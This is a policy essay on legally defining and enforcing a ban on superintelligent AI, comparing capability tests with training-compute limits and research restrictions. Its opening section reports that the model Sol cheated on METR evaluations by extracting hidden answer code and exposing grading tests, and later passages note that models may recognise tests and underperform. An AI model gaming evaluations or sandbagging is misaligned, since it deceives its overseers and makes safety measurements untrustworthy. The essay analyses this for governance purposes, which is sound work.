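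METR caught Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same basic software. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. On others, its trial submissions included code that revealed the hidden tests METR would use to grade it.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
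| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The estimates diverge because the long end of the curve depends on the few tasks that take people longest. If METR counts cheating on those tasks as success instead of failure, the model's success rate barely drops across the test, and the curve reaches 50% only at task lengths far beyond the longest one tested. If METR excludes the cheating attempts, it has no data for several of the most informative long tasks. The upper end of that interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

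METR does not regard any of the three figures as robust. It still concluded, from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, that Sol could not fully automate AI research. That conclusion may well be right, but it is an expert opinion rather than the measurement a court might expect.

How a law should count cheating on a test depends on the ability the law is concerned with. If a model steals the answer to a research problem from somewhere its testers meant to keep closed, that is evidence that it can hack or escape control, but not that it can do research. METR's usual rule makes sense for measuring programming ability, but in a test for dangerous hacking it would lower a model's score for successfully breaking in.

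### Saturated tests and real work

A test is *saturated* when leading systems score so close to the top that their scores no longer distinguish them. ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, and Astra nearly completed it six months later. Anthropic's older automated tests of AI research are also saturated. Recent models beat the best human results on many of them, so the company did not run them on Mythos 5.1.

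A company can drop a test from a voluntary policy once it stops being informative. If a statute had made the best human result on those tests the threshold for a ban, Anthropic's recent models would be illegal, even though its staff found that they fell well short of a human researcher. Parliament or Congress would then have to amend the law or let officials set a new test. The problem seems to be growing. A November report by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) is titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly, and are getting harder to measure*.

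Models pass such tests without being able to replace researchers partly because test tasks are unusually easy to grade. Before Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, METR tried it on a version of a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The model did markedly better than Fable 5 and Opus 5, but it performed below expert level on an open-ended research project and a set of conceptual arguments, which both required more judgment. METR suspects that much real AI research is more like these last two tasks, because researchers have to choose what to try when each experiment is expensive and results come slowly.

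Anthropic has built a test called CoBench that is closer to its own work. The model gets a snapshot of the company's code, logs and internal messages from a past date, and must diagnose a problem that engineers later solved. Anthropic thinks a model that could replace its research staff would score at least 85%. Mythos 5.1 scored slightly below Opus 5, possibly because it tended to run shorter investigations, although staff found it somewhat more useful for this kind of work. A government could not easily build a test like this for every developer, since each version would depend on a company's private records.

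A model can also make people more productive without speeding up their whole field by as much. Anthropic's staff estimated that Mythos Preview, an earlier model, made them about four times as productive, but the company estimated that it less than doubled the pace of overall progress. METR suspects that the staff's estimate was too high. Even if it was right, a team that writes code four times as fast may still have to wait just as long for experiments to finish.

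### Testing a model before it exists

A ban on development must apply before a model is finished, because the developer could already use a finished model internally, or someone could steal it. The ban therefore requires tests during training, or a forecast reliable enough to justify stopping a project.

Developers save copies of a model, called snapshots, during training. Anthropic usually evaluates several of them before making a final decision. A law could require a halt if any snapshot passed the test. But an early snapshot can be weaker than the finished model, because later training and a better harness add abilities. Astra's scores show how much a harness alone can add.

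Testing also takes time. METR had access to Mythos 5.1 for ten business days. During METR's longer investigation of Anthropic, the company completed training runs for three unreleased models in July, in August and September, and in September and October. METR published its verdict on Anthropic's models as of 15 July almost four months later. A regulator working at the same speed would always be assessing old systems.

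Forecasts could give earlier warning, but they work better for average performance than for a particular ability. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI said it had predicted the model's success on a set of programming problems from models that used at most about a thousandth of the computing power, but acknowledged that some abilities remained hard to predict. Anthropic's early policy called for a sixfold safety buffer in scale, so that tests would give warning before a larger model became dangerous. In October 2024 the company admitted that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish that buffer, and that it could not make such predictions confidently with its techniques.

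Forecasts about small steps have been more accurate. In 2025 METR judged that incremental development of models like GPT-5 was unlikely to create a risk from automated research or from a model replicating out of control. It later tested one such successor, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and measured a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, which was in line with the trend. METR found no reason to change its view.

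Recent larger steps have been harder to foresee. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 scored 0.4% on ARC-AGI-3 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. Astra then scored 62.7% on the standard harness. Someone extrapolating from the first two scores would have predicted about 15% if they expected the same gain in points, or an impossible 152% if they expected improvement by the same factor.

Capability trends can also be misread. On Anthropic's own index, the company says, Mythos Preview jumped above the earlier trend, and it interpreted the models it released afterwards as a return to the old rate of improvement from a higher starting point. METR, which also had data on unreleased models, found that the rate itself had increased. According to Mowshowitz, METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.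 Such forecasts could help a regulator decide when to test, but they would be weak evidence in a prosecution over a model that had not finished training.

In November, OpenAI published figures for how the *perplexity* of its models had improved and suggested using this simpler measure to pace the industry, Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196*. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, so lower is better. A company can track it throughout training, before the model is ready for a test of hacking or research. But nobody knows what level of perplexity would correspond to the ability to resist shutdown. Training compute gives an even earlier signal, because a company has to plan it before training starts.

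### How a developer could avoid passing

Companies now usually want high scores. TNW reports that Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy use "benchmaxxing" to mean rerunning a test under different conditions until the score improves. If a high score triggered a ban, a company could instead search for the conditions that produced the lowest score. OpenAI argued in July that ARC Prize's standard harness made its models look worse than they were, but under such a ban it would have a reason to defend that harness.

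Some of this searching would be hard to distinguish from ordinary work. OpenAI changed five of the figures in its launch post for Astra after publishing it, according to a *Fortune* investigation that TNW describes. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI, a data company, told *Fortune* that scores routinely shift in the hours before a launch because the model version, the harness and the grading are still changing. He suggested companies should say what changed when they revise a published figure. An inspector would need the same information about results that companies never published.

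A developer could also put too little effort into *elicitation*, the process of bringing out what a model can do. If a model solves a problem in 20% of attempts, a tester who allows one attempt will usually see a failure, while one who allows five will see at least one success about 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵). Anthropic disclosed in 2024 that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, including asking a model to reason in steps, though it thought the risk that it had seriously underestimated its models was low. The company had no ban to avoid, which suggests that weak elicitation can result from haste alone and that prosecutors would struggle to prove it was deliberate.

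Training can also lower a score, because a model that has learned to refuse dangerous requests may refuse the test even if it has the knowledge to pass. Anthropic found that refusals lowered its models' scores on some biology tests, so for those tests it used a version without the usual safeguards. OpenAI gave METR a similar version of Sol. A law would have to guarantee testers access to such a version.

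Developers can also train a model on tasks like those in the test. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had done this for tasks similar to the speed contest, which would make Mythos 5.1's result there a poor guide to its general research ability. A developer trying to stay under a pass mark could instead leave such tasks out of the training data and still improve the model at everything related to them.

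A company can avoid a test on products simply by not selling the product. Anthropic said in its August risk report that it had no plans to release two models, which it called Model 1 and Model 2. A model can speed up AI research without leaving the company that built it, so a rule that applied only at release would miss the danger that the research threshold is meant to catch. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill defines deployment as giving access to people outside the developer's custody, so its ban on untested deployment would not cover an internal model. Its separate duty to take part in testing would cover one, because that duty applies to developers from the moment they take steps to start a large training run.

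Models can sometimes recognise a test or underperform on one without any instruction from their developer. METR saw Sol reason a good deal about its test environment. A low score is therefore weaker evidence than a high one, because a model may fail a test of an ability it has but must have the ability to pass honestly.

### Independent testers and safety margins

Supporters of capability tests can answer much of this by proposing that someone other than the developers control the tests. METR already does some of this testing, but on terms that the companies set. OpenAI required METR to sign a confidentiality agreement and to get its approval before publishing the evaluation of Sol. METR says that OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions, but that the public should not rely on the evaluation as formal oversight. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in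 October 2026* (2026), the testers could state their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping its competitors.

A statute could strengthen testers' position. Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, officials could demand a model's code, training data and weights. Its testing programme would use teams as skilled as sophisticated attackers and, where feasible, arrange blind evaluations and classified assessments by third parties. Classification would protect trade secrets without letting the company edit the findings, but the public could not see the evidence and would have to trust those who had.

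Testers would also need access before a model was finished. METR argues that an ordinary test shortly before release cannot show whether a model has learned to evade monitoring, because finding out requires deep access to the company's internal systems. OpenAI has started to host what Mowshowitz, in *AI #195*, calls "somewhat embedded evaluators". Testers who worked inside a company throughout training could choose which snapshots of a model to test, look for the best harness and notice a model that the company did not intend to sell, but they would still need the legal power to stop a training run.

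Because some uncertainty remains, lawmakers should leave a safety margin by setting the pass mark below the level they consider dangerous. Suppose they decided that a time horizon of 40 hours was dangerous. With cheating counted as failure, Sol's interval runs from 5 to 40 hours. A prosecutor could not prove that Sol had reached that level, because its horizon might be only 5 hours. Under a system of prior approval, the developer would have to prove that Sol was below that level, and it could not do so either, because the interval extends to 40 hours.

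A margin wide enough to cover that eightfold range would put the pass mark at 5 hours and catch many models that could do nothing dangerous. Legislators could keep the mark that low if passing led only to a pause while testers examined the model more closely. If passing led to prison or the deletion of the model, they would face heavy pressure to raise the mark, which would shrink the margin.

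## Training compute as the trigger

*Training compute* is the amount of arithmetic used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A law that used it as the trigger could stop a project before training began, while the developer was still seeking chips and electricity. But training compute doesn't measure what a model can do, which is what the ban is meant to restrict. The capability that a given amount of compute produces changes every year, and developers can also change it deliberately.

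### Counting the operations

Engineers estimate the training compute of a language model with a short formula:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters, the numbers inside the model that training adjusts. D is the number of tokens the model processes in training. A token is a piece of text, on average about three-quarters of an English word. To predict the next token, the computer does one multiplication and one addition for each parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations for each one, for a total of about six per parameter for each token.

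Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³), or about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, the figure Meta published in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

An inspector who distrusts a company's description of its model can estimate training compute from the hardware instead. Meta reported using about 30.8 million hours of computing time on H100s, a widely used AI chip made by Nvidia. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, and Meta's chips ran at about 40% of that speed. Multiplying the actual speed by the computing time gives 4.4 × 10²⁵ operations, 17% more than the formula gives. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose AI models accept either method and allow a 30% margin of error.

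Some models use only some of their parameters at a time. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any one token. Based on those 37 billion, its training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Counting all 671 billion would give 6 × 10²⁵, which is above the European Union's limit. The smaller number is correct because unused parameters add no operations. A statute can avoid this mistake by counting operations instead of parameters.

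Drafters favor training compute as a trigger partly because it is hard to hide. Meta used up to about 16,000 H100 chips to train Llama 3.1, and the chips alone would draw about 11 megawatts, the same as 9,000 American homes. Few companies can make such chips, so authorities can track new ones from the factory.

A compute limit also avoids most of the constitutional problems a vague ban could face. An engineer can find out in advance whether a training run would break the law, and a prosecutor can prove the offence from electricity bills and computer logs, without asking a jury to decide whether the model is superintelligent.

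### What each limit triggers

The main proposals and laws differ ten-thousandfold in where they put the line, and attach very different consequences to it.

| Text | Training compute | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ | Presumption that the model poses systemic risk, with duties to test it, report serious incidents and secure it |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill (S. 2938) | More than 10²⁶ | Developer must join a federal testing programme before release |
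| Sanders–Casar bill, House version, according to press reports | 10²⁵ | Temporary pause on development |
| MIRI's draft agreement | More than 10²⁴ | Ban on training |
| MIRI's draft agreement | Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Training only with approval and monitoring |

The European limit creates a presumption of systemic risk. A company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that its model has crossed or will cross the limit, but it may argue that the model does not pose such a risk. The Commission can also apply the same duties to a model below the limit if it judges the model equally capable.

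The compute threshold in Hawley and Blumenthal's Senate bill matches the one in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which required companies to report large training runs until Trump revoked it in January 2025. Both texts count "integer or floating-point operations", so a developer cannot lower the total by doing part of the training in whole-number arithmetic. The bill defines computing power as the resources used to "train, validate, deploy, and run" AI, but the limit applies to systems "trained using" that much, so answering users' questions presumably does not count. The bill does not specify whether later rounds of training are added to the original run.

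The figure for the Sanders–Casar pause comes from press reports of the House bill, which differ on whether the limit covers a run of exactly 10²⁵. The Standard gives the limit as "at least" 10²⁵, and HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年*, a Hong Kong news report, also includes a run of that size. Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban as Democrats Prepare to Take Control*, writes "more than". The difference doesn't matter in practice, because nobody can estimate a run's compute that precisely.

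According to The Standard, the bill's pause would bar companies from training, modifying or fine-tuning a covered system, or deploying one they had not already released. Companies also use fine-tuning to correct released models. If users found a way to make a chatbot explain how to build a weapon, its developer would normally retrain it to refuse. Unless the bill exempts such repairs, the developer could only filter the chatbot's answers or withdraw it during the pause. Roll Call reports that after the pause, companies would have to submit their plans to the new department before development and get its final approval before public release.

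### MIRI's reasons for a lower line

MIRI's limits are far lower because they are meant to stop progress towards superintelligence altogether. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would rather set the limit too low than too high, because nobody knows what scale of training would produce a dangerous model and the damage from too high a limit could be enormous. They also expect that by the time governments adopt an agreement, better algorithms and data will let a training run of any given size produce a more capable model.

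Proponents of a limit on training compute want to stop before anyone has trained a system that could cause a catastrophe, because the limit would do nothing about a dangerous model that already existed. Governments would then have to control how people used that model, which would require much more intrusive inspection. They would also have to control the use of a model that could automate much of AI research, since it might find algorithms efficient enough to make up for the limits on hardware.

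Several models that nobody calls superintelligent already exceed MIRI's upper limit. Scher and colleagues estimate that training took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on DeepSeek-V3, and about 5 × 10²⁴ for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. Anyone can download the weights of both models. The agreement would let people keep using existing models but would forbid new training runs of that size.

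The table shows how the limits would apply to a new training run as large as the one used for each model. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, estimated the figure for Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI.

| Model | Training compute | MIRI's draft | 10²⁵ limits | 10²⁶ limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3.1 × 10²³ | Needs approval | Below | Below |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | 4 × 10²⁴ | Forbidden | Below | Below |
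| gpt-oss-120B (2025) | 5 × 10²⁴ | Forbidden | Below | Below |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Forbidden | Above | Below |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10²⁶ | Forbidden | Above | Above |

By June 2025 Epoch had identified more than 30 models trained with over 10²⁵ FLOP. OpenAI refused to disclose GPT-4's training compute in 2023, and outsiders have had to estimate the figures for its flagship models since then. Astra very probably exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP too, so the Sanders–Casar pause would apply to it.

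A limit this low also covers some systems that are neither general nor intended to be. EvolutionaryScale says it used about 1.07 × 10²⁴ operations to train ESM3, its protein-design model, which is 7% above MIRI's upper limit. Scher and colleagues want exceptions for safe systems with a specific use, such as self-driving cars. A protein model would be a harder case, because it can't seize power but might help somebody design a toxin.

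### What sixteen chips can do

Enforcing a limit on training compute requires a way to find illegal runs, so MIRI's draft also limits hardware. It would prohibit anyone from keeping more computing power than 16 H100s provide outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

If each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second and runs at 50% of that speed, 16 of them do 8 × 10¹⁵ a second. They would reach 10²² operations in about 14.5 days and 10²⁴ in about four years. Some developers already train with 8-bit arithmetic, which is less precise but makes an H100 about twice as fast, and this would halve both times.

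The chip limit therefore makes it impractical to train a forbidden model on one small, unmonitored cluster. It does not prevent anyone from secretly training a model that needs approval, since such a cluster can reach the lower threshold in two weeks. Completing a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days would take about 260 H100s, worth roughly $8 million at the same price. Inspectors would have a fair chance of finding them in one building, but less if the owner spread them over 17 buildings.

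Newer chips are faster, so the limit allows fewer of them. Nvidia's B200 has about 2.25 times the 16-bit speed of an H100, and manufacturers commonly sell it in servers of eight. If officials compared chips by that speed alone, a single B200 server would count as 18 H100s, and a university department that bought one would have to keep it at a monitored site.

To enforce the limit, governments would have to find the chips that people already own. Scher and colleagues suggest using sales records, compulsory reporting, electricity consumption, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. They argue that officials could not ignore old chips even if new ones will soon outnumber them, because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, and a hidden cluster is just as dangerous if the world's total stock has doubled. At monitored sites, inspectors would need continuing physical access until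 engineers developed tamper-resistant ways for a chip to report how its owner was using it.

### How better algorithms erode the line

A fixed compute limit becomes weaker as researchers find ways to train an equally capable model with fewer operations. If the compute needed falls by a factor r each year, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today will take 10²⁴ / rᵗ after t years.

| Fall in compute needed each year | After one year | After two years | After three years | Time until it reaches 10²² |
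|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 3.3 × 10²³ | 1.1 × 10²³ | 3.7 × 10²² | 4.2 years |
| 6× | 1.7 × 10²³ | 2.8 × 10²² | 4.6 × 10²¹ | 2.6 years |
| 16× | 6.3 × 10²² | 3.9 × 10²¹ | 2.4 × 10²⁰ | 1.7 years |

After three years of improvement at 3× a year, 16 H100s could train such a model in less than eight weeks, instead of the four years they would need today. At 6× a year, they could do it in a week, and MIRI's draft would not require approval for a run that small. People could then build, unmonitored and within the chip limit, the kind of model the training limit was meant to prevent.

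MIRI's figure of 3× a year comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. They compared models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. The 95% confidence interval is 5 to 14 months, or 5.3× to 1.8× a year. They measured how well models predicted text, so their estimate may not apply to hacking or scientific research.

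Later estimates are mostly higher. In January 2025 Anthropic's Dario Amodei guessed about 4× a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which Ho also worked on, compared scores on a range of tests and found faster progress than the earlier study; 6× is a reasonable figure for this faster case. In December 2025 Aaron Scher, who co-wrote MIRI's draft, suggested in a LessWrong post that the compute needed to catch up with an earlier model had recently fallen by 16× to 60× a year. He warned that his quick analysis might contain major mistakes. His figure includes improvements made after the main training run and covers developers who were copying a known achievement, which is easier than reaching it first. But those are the developers that regulators setting a compute limit have to worry about. At 60× a year, the compute needed to match a model trained at MIRI's upper line would fall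 to its lower line in about 13 months.

Small training runs may benefit less from algorithmic progress. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues tested many of the innovations behind the historical trend and found that most of the gain came from changes that help large models much more than small ones. If that continues, the capability of an unmonitored cluster will grow more slowly than the table suggests. The estimates are too far apart for a legislature to know what a limit chosen now will permit in five years.

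Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, by itself cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2. They worry that inspectors might have little warning of another such discovery, whereas they could see steady progress coming.

MIRI's limits have already lost some of their force. MIRI thought in 2025 that the agreement would be enough if governments adopted it at once. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a legal training run of just under 10²⁴ operations could now produce a model that took about 3 × 10²⁴ a year ago, which is close to the figure for DeepSeek-R1. At the same rate, by the end of the seven-year Hawley–Blumenthal programme, a developer could use about 4.6 × 10²² operations to match a model that now takes 10²⁶, the bill's limit. That is less than a two-thousandth of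 the limit. The bill does ask officials to propose ways of keeping regulation up to date as algorithms improve.

### Copying a larger model

A developer can also get round a compute limit by building on someone else's work. In *distillation*, a smaller model learns to imitate examples produced by a large one. In January 2025 DeepSeek reported that it had trained smaller models on about 800,000 examples generated with the help of R1. One of them, a version of Alibaba's Qwen with 32 billion parameters, scored 72.6% on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics contest for school students. A similar model that DeepSeek trained by large-scale trial and error, without copying R1, scored 47%.

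The copying needed very little compute. If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens and Qwen was trained on them twice, the extra training took about 1.6 × 10²¹ operations, well below MIRI's lower limit. Training the original Qwen model had taken about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations, above the upper limit. Whether such a project was legal would therefore depend on whether the developer had to count the compute used to train the original model.

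Counting that compute would still leave out the compute used to train the teacher, in this case R1. The recitals of the EU AI Act, which explain how to read it, count the compute used to generate synthetic training data but do not mention the compute used to train the model that generates it. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 dealt with distillation more directly. It covered a model distilled from one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations if the distilled model cost more than $5 million to train. To enforce such a rule, officials would need to know which model was distilled from which, and a developer could hide that more easily than 16,000 chips.

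Under MIRI's agreement, anyone who had downloaded an existing teacher model, such as R1 or gpt-oss-120B, could still use it to train smaller models, although training above the lower limit would need approval.

### Reinforcement learning and longer thinking

Developers used to use nearly all of a model's training compute for *pre-training*, in which the model learns to predict text. They now use more for *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. In DeepSeek's experiments, reinforcement learning raised the score of a version of V3 on the same mathematics contest from about 16% to more than 70%. The company estimated that the additional training for R1 cost $294,000, compared with about $5.6 million for V3.

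A law that counted only pre-training would miss this improvement. It would also miss a lot of compute, since xAI says it ran reinforcement learning for Grok 4 "at pretraining scale". California's 2025 law on frontier AI, which has the same 10²⁶ limit as the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, expressly counts compute used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as for the original run.

Even with a clause like California's, training compute is harder to calculate than it appears from the formula. In reinforcement learning, a model may generate thousands of tokens per attempt and may learn little from most attempts. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and learning from it takes several more. A company that counted only the learning would underreport its compute. Inspectors would also find it harder to recognise an illegal run from the outside, because a data centre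 looks much the same whether a model is generating answers for training or for customers.

GPT-5 shows how much these methods have weakened the link between training compute and ability. Epoch estimated in September 2025 that OpenAI had used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, released about six months earlier. OpenAI had got better results by using more compute for reinforcement learning and less for pre-training. A compute limit set between the two models would have banned GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable GPT-5. Epoch expected the drop in compute to be temporary, because OpenAI would soon have enough chips to expand both kinds of training, and thought GPT-6 would probably take more compute than GPT-4.5.

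A company can also move compute from training to use by giving a model more time to reason or more attempts at a problem. In December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on an early version of the ARC-AGI test, and 87.5% when it used 172 times as much compute. Epoch's *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023) estimated that, for several techniques, a developer could cut training compute about tenfold by using 10 to 100 times as much compute for each answer.

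This would be expensive for a company serving millions of customers, but someone who wanted only a few answers, such as a working cyberweapon or a better training algorithm, might find it cheap. MIRI's limit on chips offers some protection here that its limit on training does not, because 16 H100s can do only a limited amount of computation. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the shift towards computing at the time of use is an early sign that their plan may depend too heavily on today's methods.

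### Splitting a run and modifying a model

If a limit applied to each run separately, a company could train a model for 9 × 10²³ operations, save it, and start again from the saved copy. After ten such runs, it would have trained the model with 9 × 10²⁴ operations, though no single run would have crossed MIRI's upper threshold. Drafters can close this gap by counting operations cumulatively across runs, as the EU AI Act does. An investigator could then add up the operations from the company's records.

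A developer can also spread one training run across many places. Training normally requires chips to exchange results constantly over very fast connections, so companies put them in one building. In *DiLoCo* (2023), Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind let eight groups of chips work separately and combine their results occasionally. This cut communication by a factor of 500 with no loss of performance in their experiments. The following year, the company Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, using computers on three continents. The formula gives 6 × 10²² operations, enough to need approval under MIRI's draft. The project used at most 14 machines at a time, each with eight H100s. If a chip limit counted each site separately, each machine would be legal. Inspectors would therefore have to count all the chips that work together, wherever they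 are.

Distributed training is still slower and harder to organise than training in one place, and nobody has publicly trained a leading model this way. It would be most useful to someone who needed only a small training run, and more runs will be small as better algorithms reduce the compute required.

A company could also move the whole training run to another country. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, it might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. According to Roll Call, Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. His bill would direct the new department to pursue such an agreement with the State Department's help.

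Compute is hardest to count when one company modifies another's model. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest that the second company becomes responsible for the result as its provider when the modification uses more than a third as much compute as the original training. If the original took 3 × 10²⁵ operations, a company could add almost 10²⁵, roughly the amount that creates a presumption of systemic risk, without counting as the provider. Three companies in succession could each add just under a third of the original compute, nearly doubling the total.

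The guidelines deal with paperwork, and their one-third threshold spares small businesses from documenting a model they have barely changed. That threshold would be far too lenient in a ban. The extra training that turned V3 into R1 cost about 5% as much as V3 itself, so if another company had done it, the modification would have fallen well below one-third despite the leap in mathematical ability. Davidson and colleagues likewise found that fine-tuning typically costs less than 1% of the original training. A ban would therefore have to count all of a model's earlier training towards every modification, however small. Anyone who adapted a published model above the limit would then need an exemption, even a student who spent an afternoon fine-tuning it to write in Welsh.

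### A ban or a first filter

Sara Hooker, who then led the AI company Cohere's research laboratory, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that governments had chosen these numbers with little evidence about the risk at each level. She pointed out that small recent models often outperform much larger older ones. In one of her examples, Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, released in 2024, did better than Falcon 180B, released in 2023. According to the formula, training Falcon took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations and training the small Llama took about 7 × 10²³. MIRI's draft would forbid a new run the size of Falcon's but allow one the size of Llama's with approval.

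Hooker does not reject compute as a measure altogether, but she says governments that use it should adjust the limit as the field changes and combine it with other signs of risk.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) accepts that compute is a crude measure of risk and defends compute limits only as a first filter. It proposes that regulators use a limit to identify the few models that deserve a closer look, then test what those models can do to decide what precautions they need. A limit also spares most companies and university laboratories from any regulation, because they never train anything so large.

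The European and Hawley–Blumenthal limits work broadly in this way. If a harmless model crosses one, its developer has to do some testing and paperwork. The Sanders–Casar pause is more severe but temporary. Only MIRI would use a compute limit to forbid a model permanently, or at least until the agreement ended, regardless of what the model could do.

Critics could fairly object that this uses a measure of compute to decide which models are banned, rather than which ones to test. MIRI would reply that using compute as a filter requires reliable tests for the models it flags, and that nobody can yet predict when a model will develop dangerous abilities. The reply has some force, since tests already have trouble keeping up with existing models. But it depends on a high estimate of the danger, because the rule would ban training new models like gpt-oss-120B, which people use for ordinary work.

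A low limit also makes more sense as a temporary measure than as a permanent one. Officials could keep lowering it as algorithms improve, but Scher and colleagues expect widespread consumer computers would eventually be powerful enough to matter. They doubt governments could monitor these computers and think it would be wrong to try, so they would also restrict research into better algorithms.

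## Prohibiting research by its aim or method

A legislature can also forbid an activity regardless of what system it produces. In *What could a policy banning AGI look like?* (2024), a blogger who writes as TsviBT asked how a government could stop research aimed at building things "more capable in general than humanity". He calls these AGI, though most writers would call them superintelligence. Export controls on chips and compulsory safety tests did not answer his question, because they slow or regulate AI without forbidding such research.

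He suggested three possible offences: writing an AGI, paying someone whose job description explicitly mentions making one, and conspiring to write one. A statute would replace "AGI" with something like "computer programs that learn, perform tasks, or answer questions in full generality".

TsviBT expected a ban to slow AGI research even if people could evade it, because researchers generally want to publish and to do work that their society considers good or at least harmless. In the MIRI paper *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) guesses that criminal penalties would cut the effort going into the most advanced AI research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative.

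### Proving an aim

TsviBT doubts that the difficulty of defining AGI rules out a ban, because courts already judge what people intended and believed. Whether a killing is murder or self-defence, for example, can depend on the killer's state of mind. But murder also requires a death. If a law banned research by its aim, the researcher's state of mind would be almost the whole crime, since writing code and training models would remain legal for anyone with a different purpose.

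Britain's Terrorism Act 2006 prohibits conduct by its aim. Any conduct in preparation for an act of terrorism is a crime, even something as ordinary as renting a van, and the maximum sentence is life imprisonment. Prosecutors prove the aim from messages, internet searches and purchases that make little sense for any other purpose.

AI companies currently provide evidence of their aim by announcing that they want to build superintelligence. If a ban passed, their lawyers would tell them to stop saying so. Investigators could still find training data on every subject, tests in dozens of fields, large orders for chips, and code that lets a model run its own experiments. But a company building a better office assistant might have all of these too. Such evidence would show that the company wanted a more capable general model, but not how capable. TsviBT foresaw a similar defence, in which a company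 says it is building a general scientific tool that is good at thinking and bad at acting.

Testimony from former employees would be better evidence. A company that hires hundreds of researchers has to give them some idea of what they are working towards, and a witness can explain a euphemism to a jury. Telling staff never to discuss the goal might not protect the company either. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), the US Supreme Court treated a company as knowing a fact if it believed the fact was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it. This doctrine helps a prosecutor prove knowledge, but it is less useful if the law requires proof of purpose.

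A ban based on intent is harder to apply when researchers sincerely disagree about whether superintelligence is possible. A researcher who thinks it is impossible cannot intend to build it, even if she invents the method that makes it possible. A colleague who runs the same experiments expecting them to lead to superintelligence could go to prison. ControlAI's offence of reckless disregard would not apply to the sceptic either, unless she knew of the risk.

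Well-intentioned research can also produce more capable systems. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train AI systems using human judgments of the systems' behaviour, partly because they wanted systems that would do what people meant. OpenAI later used this method to make GPT-3 follow instructions, and then to build ChatGPT. A ban based on aim would probably have allowed the original research, but a ban based on method might have stopped it.

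In MIRI's draft agreement, Scher and colleagues avoid the need to prove a developer's aim by having governments assume that any developer who breaks the training limits without authorisation was trying to create superintelligence. Governments can agree to treat one another's projects that way, but an American prosecutor could not ask a jury to do so. In *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979), the Supreme Court ruled for a man convicted of deliberate homicide because the judge had told the jury that the law presumes people intend the ordinary consequences of their actions. Congress would have to make exceeding the limits a crime in itself, whatever the developer's aim.

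### What MIRI would restrict

Article VIII of the draft mostly classifies research by its likely effect. It restricts work that would "materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence) or make the agreement harder to verify. The first of its four examples is better methods for training general-purpose AI, if they would make models significantly more capable or dramatically reduce the computing they need. Another is research on training a model across many scattered sites, or on training methods designed to evade the compute limits. The other two are better ways of manufacturing AI chips and more efficient chip designs.

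Without restrictions on research, better algorithms would gradually make the limits on training compute ineffective. Scher and colleagues also worry that AI approaches other than today's machine learning might need so little computing that the limits would never apply. They would allow restrictions on research into AI modelled on the brain's wiring, or into reviving the hand-written logic programs of earlier decades.

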